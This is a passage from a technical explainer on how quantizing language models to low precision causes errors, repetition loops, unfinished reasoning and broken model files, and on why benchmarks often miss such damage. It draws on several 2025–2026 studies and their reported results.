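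| | Token with an outlier | Token without |
|---|---|---|
| Running vector | (20, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1, 1) |
| After division | (2.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (1.5, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76) |
| After the learned weights | (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.15, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76) |

The second vector was just over an eighth as long as the first and is now five times as long. Rounding the next layer's weights therefore causes about five times as much error for the second token as for the first.

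These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and more precise weights near the end do not undo them. On the tenth of documents with the largest errors, 3-bit AWQ raised the perplexity of a 12-billion-weight Mistral model from 5.60 to 8.67. Restoring the last seven layers to 16 bits only lowered it to 8.05. Chang and colleagues then copied some activations from the original model into the 3-bit one. Copying the outputs of the gates, which control how much of each number passes through a feed-forward layer, reduced perplexity to 6.13.

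The precision of the gates' own weights mattered much less. On Llama 3 8B, perplexity was 6.53 when the gates received correct inputs and 10.45 when they had 16-bit weights but damaged inputs. So most of the error was already in the activations that reached the gates.

The documents on which low-bit models' predictions worsened most looked ordinary and covered all 24 topics in the classification Chang and colleagues used. Predictions worsened little on text that the original model had predicted poorly, but a lot on many documents it had predicted well, perhaps because those predictions had more room to get worse. In a quiz about people and things of varying fame, a 3-bit version of the Mistral model lost more than ten points of accuracy on those of middling popularity and least on the most obscure and the most famous.

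### Models that reuse their layers

Looped models pass each token through the same layers several times, which gives them more computation without more weights. Each pass starts from the previous pass's rounded result. If e is the error before a pass, the error after it is at most

new rounding error + γ × e

where γ measures how strongly the layers amplify a change in their input. If every pass adds an error of 1 and γ is 2, the error can reach 15 after four passes.

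In *LoopQ*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested standard quantization methods on Ouro 1.4B, which runs its 24 layers four times. With 4-bit weights and activations, perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, rose from 6.2 to over 1,000 under every standard method they tried. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the best standard method reached 6.9, so most of the damage came from the 4-bit activations.

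Most of the accuracy loss probably came from applying one set of scales to activations that change between passes, rather than from errors compounding. In one control, Fang and colleagues stored four copies of the layers and quantized each for its own pass. Errors still carried over from one pass to the next, but average accuracy on five tests was 61.4%, against 64.1% in BF16 and 23.6% with a single quantized copy. The four copies took more memory than the BF16 model. Fang and colleagues' own method keeps one copy but gives each pass its own activation scales and corrects the vector between passes. It reached 59.0% in less than half the memory.

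### Seven broken files in the Ollama library

These experiments explain how a low-bit model can go wrong. To find out how often the files people download do go wrong, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from the official Ollama library in August 2026 for *Broken on Arrival*. The sample included every file of up to 8 GB in 15 families of instruction-following models that can write code, and 291 of the files were quantized.

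Patodiya first tested each file on 15 easy tasks from HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests. She marked a file as suspect if it solved at most two while the higher-precision versions of the same model typically solved at least eight. She then ran the suspect files on all 164 tasks.

Seven files were suspects. Six of them solved none of the 164 tasks, and the other solved six. Four were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (Q2_K, Q3_K_S, Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L), one was a Q2_K version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, and two were versions of Llama 3.2 1B. All seven were among the 48 files at the 2-bit and 3-bit levels of models with at most 4 billion weights, so about one in seven files in that group did not work. None of the other 257 files was a suspect.

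The table shows how four of the files answered the simplest task, a one-line function that returns the length of a string.

| File | Answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q2_K | "program9 demon1 bil mess(bil is sports Audi program program program", and so on up to the length limit |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q3_K_S | "def strlen(s >>> strlen('')" |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q3_K_M | "To calculate the length of a given string in Python, .", then a function with a description but no code |
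| Phi-3.5-mini, Q2_K | an import statement with the sentence "This is a Python script that solves the following problem in various ways" |

The third answer is the most deceptive, because someone skimming it would see fluent English and a plausible function name.

Patodiya first concluded that Ollama's conversions were defective, because another distributor's files of the same models worked. But that distributor had used an importance matrix, so the files also differed in how they were made. For the revised study, she downloaded the original weights of five of the seven files and quantized them herself without calibration. Her Qwen files matched Ollama's in all 434 weight tables and gave identical answers on all 15 tasks. Her Phi-3.5 file matched Ollama's in all 197 tables once she used an older recipe for 32 of them.

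So each of the five files was the exact result of a standard recipe that does not work for that model, and none was corrupt. The failure also appeared on NVIDIA and Apple hardware and on a CPU, which rules out a single bad kernel as the cause. Patodiya did not rebuild the two Llama files, because Meta's licence restricts access to the weights. Calibrated versions from Unsloth also failed, so the cause of those failures is still unknown.

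### What calibration recovered

Patodiya then quantized Qwen2.5-Coder-3B again with the same software and the same number of bits in every table, but used an importance matrix computed from about 51,000 tokens of either Wikipedia text or Python code.

| Level | Perplexity, uncalibrated | Perplexity, calibrated | Tasks solved, uncalibrated | Tasks solved, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 66,391 | 14–15 | 0 | 106–113 |
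| Q3_K_S | 920 | 214–217 | 0 | 13–30 |
| Q3_K_M | 333 | 71–73 | 0 | 76–89 |
| Q3_K_L | 373 | about 70 | 0 | 80–86 |

For comparison, the model's perplexity was 11.5 in FP16 and 12.1 in the library's uncalibrated Q4_K_M file. Ollama's 4-bit version solved 132 tasks. The Q3_K_S range includes a file calibrated by another distributor, so Q3_K_S was weak regardless of who did the calibration. The two calibration texts gave perplexities within 4% of each other, but models quantized with the matrix from Python code solved 6 to 13 more tasks at each level.

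The calibrated 2-bit file did better than the 3-bit ones, and Patodiya could not explain why. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the calibration text itself, because supplying an importance matrix also changes how llama.cpp searches for scales at these quantization levels.

Calibration helped Phi-3.5 less. Storing its 32 attention tables in 3 bits instead of 2, as llama.cpp now does, raised the number of tasks it solved from 0 to 21, and an importance matrix raised it to 37. The 4-bit version solved 74.

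The uncalibrated recipe does not always fail. The library's 2-bit and 3-bit files of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B also match Patodiya's uncalibrated versions exactly, and they solved 13 to 15 of the 15 easy tasks. However, the 2-bit file solved only 10 of 49 other tasks, while a 4-bit version solved 28.

File size doesn't predict failure either. An uncalibrated 4-bit file of the 3B model solved all 15 easy tasks, although at 1.8 GB it was barely larger than the broken 1.7 GB Q3_K_L file. The nominal 2-bit and 3-bit files of the 0.5B model work because they actually use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight. Many of that model's weight tables have rows of 896 weights, which cannot be split evenly into blocks of 256, so llama.cpp uses 4-bit types for those tables instead.

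Patodiya did not trace the 3B model's failure to particular weights, so it is still unknown whether outliers like the super weights caused it. llama.cpp requires an importance matrix to produce its lowest-bit types, but by design it exempts Q2_K and the Q3_K recipes, the levels at which all seven files failed.

### Cheap checks and an acceptance test

Patodiya also tested whether simpler checks could catch the broken files.

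| Check | Broken files caught | Other files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| at least 20% of answers reach the length limit | 3 of 7 | 10 |
| many repeated six-word phrases | 3 of 7 | 4 |
| either of these, at a stricter threshold | 4 of 7 | 6 |
| perplexity at least 10 to 25 times that of FP16 | 5 of 5 measured | not measured |
| fewer than 9 of 15 easy tasks solved | 7 of 7 | 32 |

The first three checks need only the model's output, but they detect garbled or endless text and miss short, fluent nonsense. All three missed the Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Some of the other files they flagged were also nearly useless, so those flags were correct.

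Perplexity separated the groups clearly. The five broken files Patodiya measured had 27 to 5,700 times the perplexity of their FP16 originals, while the 4-bit versions of the same models stayed within about 5%. But she chose the threshold after seeing these results, and the check requires an FP16 version for comparison. High perplexity also does not always make a model useless. The calibrated Q3_K_M file had six times the normal perplexity and still solved at least 76 tasks.

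She proposes that libraries run the following test before they publish a low-bit file.

1. Compare the file's perplexity with that of the FP16 version and flag a large increase.
2. Run the 15 easy tasks, which take about 30 seconds per file on one consumer GPU. Publish the file if it solves at least nine and step 1 did not flag it.
3. If the file is flagged but is not a suspect, run the full set of 164 tasks and publish only if it solves at least 17.
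4. If the file is a suspect, rebuild it from the original weights without calibration and compare the two, which shows whether the file or the recipe is at fault. Then make a calibrated version and test that from step 1. If it fails too, do not publish that level.

Solving 17 of 164 tasks is a low threshold, so the test catches files that do not work rather than files that work badly. To see how many broken files the 15 tasks let through, Patodiya gave further tasks to 66 files that had passed them. All 66 solved at least 17 in total, so none was broken by her definition. By her cautious statistical limit, though, up to 22 of the 223 files from which she drew most of the sample could be broken.

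The evidence has other gaps. The tasks cover only Python, and Patodiya selected the 15 easy ones using the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which produced four of the seven failures. Nearly all the evidence that calibration helps comes from two models. Seven is also a minimum count, because the test compares each file with higher-precision versions of the same model. All 12 versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B scored badly, including the FP16 one, so the test flagged none of them as suspect. Their files lack a setting that specifies how to split text into tokens, but other files without it work, so the cause is unclear.

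A bad score can come from a missing prompt template rather than from rounding. Two files of the larger deepseek-coder-6.7B from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had no template and solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101.

Ollama was still serving the five rebuilt files unchanged in October 2026, with no warning on their pages. Researchers can also mistake a bad recipe for a limit of the format. Another study, SynConfRoute, measured 0% for a 2-bit Qwen2.5-Coder-3B run through Ollama and attributed the score to the low precision, but Patodiya's calibrated 2-bit version solved about two thirds of her tasks.

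### Where quality falls off in a larger model

Larger current models tolerate low precision much better. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, an article from the software company Quesma, Migdał tested Unsloth's GGUF files of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model with an August 2026 build of llama.cpp. He used GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), IFBench (instruction following) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 programming tasks that a model carries out in a command line). The third column is calculated from the file sizes.

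| File | Size | Bits per weight | Result compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 55 GB | 16 | – |
| 8-bit | 29 GB | 8.4 | no clear difference on GPQA or IFBench |
| 4-bit | 17 GB | 4.9 | no clear difference on any test |
| 2-bit | 10.7 GB | 3.1 | same on IFBench, slightly worse on GPQA, clearly worse on Terminal-Bench |
| 1-bit | 6.2 GB | 1.8 | at or below random guessing on GPQA |

The drop at 2 bits was clearest in the long programming tasks. On tasks that both the 2-bit and BF16 files solved, the 2-bit file also generated about a quarter more tokens. Each of the 89 tasks is worth more than a percentage point, so the 4-bit file could be slightly worse than BF16 even though their scores matched. Migdał did not run the 8-bit file on Terminal-Bench and did not test a 3-bit file.

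AtomicChat, which makes a local AI app, compared its 3-bit file of the same model with Unsloth's. Both were 13.8 GB, but the probabilities from AtomicChat's file differed 33% less from the original model's. AtomicChat also reported that quality falls quickly below 10 GB, whoever makes the file. *Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2*, a 10.15 GB version with 2.47 bits per weight, answered one fewer GPQA question correctly than an FP8 version, according to its makers. They did not report results on long programming tasks, where Migdał saw the largest loss. *Qwen3.8-27B · GSQ-RCO GGUFs* uses a separate precision for every weight table, chosen according to how sensitive the table is.

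The number of bits alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a file will work. The 27B model remained useful at about 3.1 bits per weight, while the uncalibrated Q3_K_L file of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B failed completely at more than 4.

### Models trained on more data

Part of the difference may come from how much text a model was trained on. Chang and colleagues cite work by Kumar and others showing that more training data makes a model harder to quantize. Patodiya cites a study by Ouyang and others in which small models trained on many tokens degraded most. A plausible reason is that longer training stores more information in each weight, so rounding removes digits that the model needs but that would be close to noise in an undertrained model.

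Small models are more exposed to this because developers often train them on about as much text as larger models in the same family, which gives them more tokens per weight. This explanation fits the finding that all seven broken files came from models with at most 4 billion weights, but it fits the Qwen2.5-Coder family badly. If the 1.5B and 3B models were trained on the same text, the smaller one should have been affected more, yet it kept working.

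### Training with the rounding included

*Quantization-aware training* continues training a finished model with rounded weights in the forward pass, as in 4-bit pretraining, so the model learns to predict well with them. It needs training data and much more computation than calibration, so most publishers of low-bit files don't use it.

It can recover most of the lost accuracy, as it did in a reinforcement learning experiment by Gu and colleagues, although a change to their training objective also contributed.

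The remaining errors still occur on the same texts. Chang and colleagues included EfficientQAT, a lightweight form of quantization-aware training, in their comparison. On a 3-bit Llama 3 70B, its errors correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of methods that do no training.

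## How rounding errors turn into repetition and unfinished answers

Low precision harms long answers more than short ones. Migdał's 2-bit version of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model followed instructions as well as the original but did clearly worse on long programming tasks. One likely reason is that a model writing 30,000 tokens computes each one from its earlier output, including any mistakes.

### How one wrong token spreads

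Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 in the middle of a long problem. The tokens 41 and 42 have nearly equal scores, and a rounding error makes the model write 41. The wrong sum stays in the text, and its keys and values stay in the KV cache, so every later token depends on it. Even if all the remaining arithmetic is exact, the final answer will probably be wrong.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied this spread by flipping bits in three open models on 13 kinds of task, with one fault per answer. Faults did the most harm while the model was processing the prompt or choosing its first token. A fault during prompt processing damages the cache that the whole answer relies on, and the first token often sets the direction of the rest. They suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results, but this would help little with errors from coarsely rounded weights,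 which would be the same both times.

### A toy calculation and its limits

Let e be the chance that a token contains an error that ruins the answer. If errors are independent and nothing repairs them, an answer of n tokens survives with probability

(1 − e)^n

At an average of one such error per 10,000 tokens, 90% of 1,000-token answers avoid these errors, but only 37% of 10,000-token answers and 5% of 30,000-token answers do. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a similar decay by assuming that errors add up and that an answer that drifts too far never recovers.

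Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the formula is too pessimistic because errors in most tokens do little harm. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If one token in 10,000 goes wrong but only errors in that 9% do damage, 76% of the 30,000-token answers contain no damaging error. They also expect errors to cluster, since a model that has made a wrong claim goes on to write text consistent with it. They have not fitted their error model to data, and the share of tokens where an error does damage may well be larger in a mathematical derivation than in ordinary prose.

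Models can also recover from mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often answers containing at least one detected mistake still reached the correct result. On a set of visual puzzles, reasoning models recovered 23% of the time, two to three times the rate of ordinary models. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, reasoning models recovered about 46% of the time, and ordinary models did about as well.

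Models have more trouble recovering from larger disturbances. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted misleading passages into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. When asked, the models could usually tell that a passage dealt with a different question, but they tended to continue from it when it appeared in their own reasoning. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after a wrong solution, but scores stayed far below those of a fresh start. A single changed token is a much milder disturbance than a whole passage, so these results probably understate how often models recover from rounding errors.

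### Right answers abandoned

Rounding can also interfere with the step that determines whether a model reconsiders its reasoning. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) used AWQ to compress a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights to 3 bits per weight. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0% and its average reasoning length grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. GPTQ did much less damage at the same precision, with 71.6% accuracy and an average of 6,800 tokens.

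GPT-5 then sorted the wrong answers by cause, after its labels had been checked against human ones. The model made 72 errors in BF16, and in 19 of them it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The 3-bit AWQ version made 265 errors, 139 of them of this kind. Abandoned answers account for 120 of the 193 extra errors.

Lotfi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the original and compressed models after identical text. The differences tended to be larger where the original model was more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.92. They were largest for tokens such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and smallest for mathematical symbols and formatting. The compressed model could still carry out a calculation, but it more often started a new line of reasoning when it could have finished.

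Subtracting a fixed penalty from the logits of 50 hesitation words shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average across five models and mostly preserved or improved accuracy. Penalizing random words had no consistent effect. On the 3-bit AWQ model, penalizing the hesitation words reduced the number of abandoned answers by up to 58%. Even if all of those had become correct, the model would have scored about 63%, so hesitation explains only part of its lost accuracy.

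### Why a repeated phrase repeats again

Full-precision models loop too, and they are the best place to study the mechanism. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer as looping if some 30-token phrase appeared in it at least 20 times. On AIME problems with greedy decoding, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its answers, and a related model with 32 billion weights looped in 37%. Harder problems generally caused more loops.

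Researchers have proposed that a model which cannot identify the next useful step falls back on an easy one, such as restating a known fact. They built a small maze to show this. At one junction, the training examples took the correct one of five paths 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. A network that cannot tell the paths apart spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Going back is then the most likely single move, at 30%, so greedy decoding picks it every time. The network they trained reached the goal in 5% of mazes, while choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

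Once a loop starts, each repetition makes the next more likely. In the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues examined, the next-token probabilities looked normal at the start of a loop, but the models grew more confident with each repetition. The researchers reproduced this in the maze by making one training example in 1,000 a pure loop. This barely changed the network's early moves, but after a few trips back to the start, the probability of going back again rose towards 1.

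A loop becomes harder to leave when each repetition makes the next one more probable. If a model has a constant 30% chance of leaving a loop at each repetition, 97% of loops end within ten repetitions. If the chance starts at 30% but halves with each repetition, about half of loops never end. Rounding is also unlikely to break such a loop, because the gap between the two highest logits is by then too wide for a small rounding error to close.

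*Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that loops usually begin when the reasoning gets stuck. Just before a model starts repeating whole statements, its attention shifts sharply towards a few tokens where it was uncertain. Loops of numbers instead start when a repeated pattern fills the recent text and crowds out the rest. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes repetition as hard to escape once the model has become nearly certain of each next token.

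Coarsely rounded weights could make loops more likely in the same way that having too few weights does, by making a useful step harder to distinguish from its alternatives. Pipis and colleagues did not test this, but it is consistent with the results for 2-bit models below.

### Errors stored in the KV cache

Rounding the KV cache adds an error that stays for the rest of the answer. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) describes the error in a cached key as at most half a rounding step and fixed once made. This error can also affect later tokens, because each new token's key depends on attention over the rounded keys and so is slightly wrong even before the software rounds it.

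Muller, Bich and colleagues (2026) point out in *KVarN* that the usual tests miss this build-up. Most of them compute all the keys and values for one long prompt together at full precision, and only then round them. But when a model writes a long answer, it computes each block of tokens from a cache that already contains rounding errors. When the researchers imitated this by rounding the cache after every block, the error in the attention outputs grew with length and exceeded the error in the usual test.

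Correcting the largest 5% of errors brought the model's final probabilities closer to the original than correcting the other 95%. The largest errors mostly changed the length of a key, which changes its attention score in proportion. If rounding makes a key 10% longer, a score of 10 becomes 11, and softmax gives that token 2.7 times as much weight relative to the others.

The KVarN method first applies a Hadamard transform, then rescales each block of 128 tokens along two directions so that every token's key keeps roughly its original length. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, with the weights at full precision.

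| KV cache | Bits per number | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Phi-4 14B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16 | 61.1% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| KIVI | 2.3 | 55.5% | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| KVQuant | 2.4 | 40.0% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| TurboQuant | about 4.5 | 48.9% | 77.0% | 74.2% |
| KVarN | 2.3 | 60.0% | 79.2% | 84.8% |

The MATH-500 results are more reliable than those for AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. KVarN almost closed the gap on Phi-4 but still lost more than three points on Qwen3-4B. Poor caches often made answers longer and worse. On programming tasks, Phi-4 with a KIVI cache wrote 4,929 tokens per answer instead of 3,015, and its score fell from 88.9% to 74.6%.

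Larger models show the same sensitivity to the number of bits. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques tested models with 30 billion to over 200 billion weights in vLLM. An FP8 cache barely lowered scores, while a 4-bit TurboQuant cache lowered them by one to four points on most tests. For a 30-billion-weight Qwen reasoning model, versions with 3-bit keys lowered scores by about 20 points on the hardest mathematics and programming tests, but only about four on the easier MATH-500. In a test of finding information in long texts, most of the loss occurred at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

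Keys are usually more sensitive to rounding errors than values, so *MixKVQ* (2025) focuses on dividing a limited memory budget among the keys in the way that distorts attention scores least. It also notes that in mathematics one corrupted number can invalidate everything derived from it.

### Two failures in 2-bit Qwen3

In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) examined how 2-bit weights affect a model's reasoning. They tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion weights on mathematics, science and common sense, keeping activations in 16 bits and allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer. They found two main failures. In a *path-finding failure*, the model starts repeating itself before it produces an answer. In a *commitment failure*, it produces an answer but keeps checking and restating it until it runs out of tokens.

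Across model-test pairs, the change in loop rate from FP16 to 2 bits had a correlation of −0.85 with the change in accuracy. This is not proof that loops cause wrong answers, since a badly damaged model might both loop more and reason worse. Alimaskina and colleagues therefore tried two interventions.

In the first, the FP16 model writes a short plan and the 2-bit model follows it. The second, *loop rescue*, checks the last 1,024 tokens for any 20-token phrase that occurs at least four times. If the model gave an answer before the loop, the software stops and returns that answer. Otherwise it discards the text and reruns the question from the beginning in FP16.

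| Model and test | FP16 | 2-bit | 2-bit with plan | 2-bit with loop rescue | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.8% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| 32B, WinoGrande (common sense) | 88.5% | 77.5% | 78.1% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 93.0% | 65.0% | 80.6% | 73.2% | 87.2% |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 92.4% | 17.2% | 26.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| 8B, GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 17.2% | 17.2% | 48.0% | 52.5% |

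Rounding errors can also lower accuracy without causing loops. In the WinoGrande row, the 32B model lost 11 points even though it finished its reasoning 98% of the time, and neither intervention recovered much of the loss. On GPQA, the 2-bit 8B model scored below the 25% expected from guessing because unfinished answers count as wrong.

Most of the 8B model's rise from 17.2% to 74.2% on MATH-500 probably comes from FP16. The 2-bit model looped in about 90% of its answers there, and in many of them it had no earlier answer to return. Where the 2-bit model failed this often, loop rescue ran only 1.09 times as fast as FP16 alone and was less accurate, so there was little reason to use 2 bits.

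Loop rescue is more useful for models that fail some of the time. In that group, the 2-bit models ran at about a quarter of the speed of FP16 because they averaged 12,222 tokens per answer instead of 1,792. With loop rescue, they ran 2.2 times as fast as FP16 when handling one request at a time, and accuracy rose by about five points.

A short token limit hides most of this damage. Alimaskina and colleagues ran the 32B model on GPQA with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. As the limit rose, FP16 accuracy improved, while 2-bit accuracy stayed nearly flat and the 2-bit model's answers grew much longer. A limit of 4,000 tokens cuts off loops before they waste much time and stops the FP16 model before it can finish some hard questions, so the 2-bit model looks faster and closer to FP16 accuracy than it is.

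These results come from one quantization method and one model family, mostly with a single run per setting. In NVFP4, both models finished almost all their reasoning, and average accuracy fell by about four points for the 8B model and one point for the 32B model.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Quantization-aware training, described in the previous section, usually teaches the low-bit model to continue text it did not write. When the model writes a long answer, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, which it was never trained to do. In *Right on Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained low-bit Qwen3 models on the models' own answers instead.

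The OnQ method first calibrates the weights. The low-bit model then writes an answer, and the full-precision original computes next-token probabilities at every point in that answer. Training moves the low-bit model's probabilities towards the original's, even after a mistake, so the low-bit model can learn how the original would continue from there.

Zheng and colleagues counted a wrong answer as repetitive if it repeated the same unit of text, such as a sentence or a formula step, about eight times in a row or for about 1,000 characters. Rechecking a result in new words did not count. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled every wrong answer twice without knowing which model wrote it, and the two passes agreed on 94% of the MATH-500 answers. The researchers settled the rest by reading them.

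| Training method | Repetitive errors, 1.7B at 2 bits on MATH-500 | Repetitive errors, 4B at 3 bits on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model | none | one answer |
| Three methods trained on fixed texts | 11.4% to 54.0% of questions | 6.7% to 11.1% |
| OnQ | 2.4% | none |

After calibration alone, repeated text made up 6.7% of the first 4,000 tokens of the 1.7B model's answers and 21.1% of everything past 8,000. So the error rate rises with length, whereas the toy calculation assumes it is constant. After 100 steps of OnQ training, the share of repeated text was about 1% throughout.

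To test whether the choice of text mattered, two copies of the model started from the same calibrated weights and trained with the same objective and number of answer tokens. The copy trained on fixed texts scored 61.0% on MATH-500, and the copy trained on its own answers scored 69.4%. The full-precision model scored 90.1%, so ending most of the loops still left a gap of about 20 points.

The 8B model did better. In 2 bits it scored 90.6% on MATH-500 after OnQ training and 65.0% after calibration alone, against 95.5% at full precision. Alimaskina and colleagues tested another 2-bit version of the same model, which scored 17.2% with a similar token limit. That low score is therefore due more to how the model was quantized than to the number of bits.

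On AIME, which needs longer reasoning, the 2-bit 8B model reached only 44.1% against 71.9%, and 23% of its answers still hit the token limit. OnQ also needs far more computation than calibration because the model must generate new answers at every training step.

### Loops with other causes

NaN logits can also fill an answer with repetition, usually of a single token such as "!". *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes flipped bits as one source of NaN. When rounding causes the loop, the logits are ordinary numbers, the answer typically starts sensibly, and the repeated unit is often a phrase or a line of working.

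Full-precision models can also loop, so finding out whether rounding causes the loops requires running the full-precision and rounded versions on the same prompts at the same temperature. The full-precision Qwen3-1.7B produced no repetitive errors on MATH-500 at temperature 0.6, while the slightly smaller DeepSeek model looped in 76% of its AIME answers with greedy decoding. These experiments used different models, tests, temperatures and definitions of a loop, so neither result could serve as a baseline for the other experiment.

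Raising the temperature removes most loops in full-precision models, though Pipis and colleagues found that small models still wrote longer answers than their larger teachers. It removed a much smaller share of loops in models with badly damaged weights. When Alimaskina and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.6 on MATH-500, the loop rate fell from 28.8% to 18.0% for the 2-bit 32B model, but only from 94.6% to 90.2% for the 8B model.

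## What benchmark scores miss

An answer that loops is obvious to anyone who reads it. Milder damage lowers average quality by a point or two, and engineers usually look for it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A benchmark can miss a real difference because it has too few questions, because its average hides the damage, or because none of its questions test the damaged ability.

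### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model can answer 80% of all questions of some kind. On 500 questions drawn at random, its score will typically be about 1.8 points above or below 80%, because some draws are easier than others. A drop to 79% is too small to distinguish from this variation.

The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. Take a test with 80% power that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. If each version answers its own random sample, the number of questions per version is about

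7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the true accuracies of the two versions. For 80% and 79%, that comes to about 25,600. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and AIME 30, and even MMLU, one of the larger tests, has about 14,000.

Faults that affect few requests are even harder to detect. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If it had made all of those answers wrong, a benchmark score of 80% would have fallen by 0.64 points, and a test would have needed about 62,000 questions per version to detect the drop.

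Giving both versions the same questions reduces these numbers a lot. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which version is better, and a paired comparison leaves them out. If f is the share of questions that exactly one version gets right, the number needed is about

7.85 × f / (p − q)²

| Questions | Share that only one version gets right | Number needed to detect a one-point fall |
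|---|---|---|
| different for each version | – | 25,600 per version |
| the same for both | 10% | 7,800 |
| the same for both | 5% | 3,900 |
| the same for both | 1% | 800 |

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, checks whether the changed answers split more unevenly than coin tosses would. *Same Request, Different Answer* found a split of 13 to 7, and 20 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 26% of the time.

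If both versions answer the same questions, about 1,200 questions would be enough to detect the 0.8% fault, provided their answers were otherwise identical. Served models rarely meet that condition, and if ordinary reruns change 5% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, the test needs about 11,000 questions. *Exact on Paper* (2026), a study of shortcuts in serving software, therefore compares the effect of each shortcut with the noise from reordering the same requests, and keeps that noise separate from the noise of restarting the server.

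### Careful quantization on standard tests

The best evidence that quantization does little harm comes from *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024), which reports more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 models. It compares BF16 with FP8, 8-bit integers, and 4-bit integer weights with 16-bit activations. The first three rows of the table give average scores on seven common tests of knowledge and reasoning. The remaining rows give averages on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond for reasoning models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1.

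| Model | BF16 | FP8 | 8-bit integers | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.1 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.4 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model, 32B | 76.3 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model, 8B | 62.9 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model, 1.5B | 50.0 | 50.2 | 48.5 | 46.8 |

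Most of these gaps are under a point, but the smallest reasoning model lost 3.2 points at 4 bits. Its scores had to be averaged over 20 answers per question because single runs on AIME varied by five points or more.

These results depend on careful tuning. On the 70B model, Kurtić and colleagues' first recipe for 8-bit integers noticeably lowered accuracy, so they added a step that shifts some of the difficulty of quantization from the activations to the weights. Calibrating the 4-bit weights on random tokens also lowered accuracy, so they used real text. An earlier study had found that the 405B model scored 10 points lower with 8-bit integers than with FP8 on a harder set of tests. Kurtić and colleagues reduced that gap to 0.7 points with tuning, so most of the earlier loss came from the recipe rather than the format.

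OpenRouter, a marketplace through which many companies serve the same open models, reported a similar result in November 2026. Providers running Qwen3.8 27B in FP16, FP8 and FP4 did not differ in task success. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tasks. By the paired formula, the smallest gap that a test of n tasks can reliably detect is 2.8 × √(f / n), where f is the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree. If f is one fifth, that gap is 5.6 points for 500 tasks and 2.8 points for 2,000. For Migdał's comparison of the same model's files on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, it is about 13 points.

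Task success can also stay level while costs rise. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* compared three providers of GLM 5.2 on OpenRouter, including the model's maker, Z.AI, which serves it in FP8. Versions that other companies had compressed to 4 bits after training used 6% more tokens per problem, and customers paid for some answers that ran on until they hit the token limit. One provider was 40% more expensive at the same listed price. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was trained for 4-bit arithmetic, behaved much more consistently across providers.

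### Answers that change in both directions

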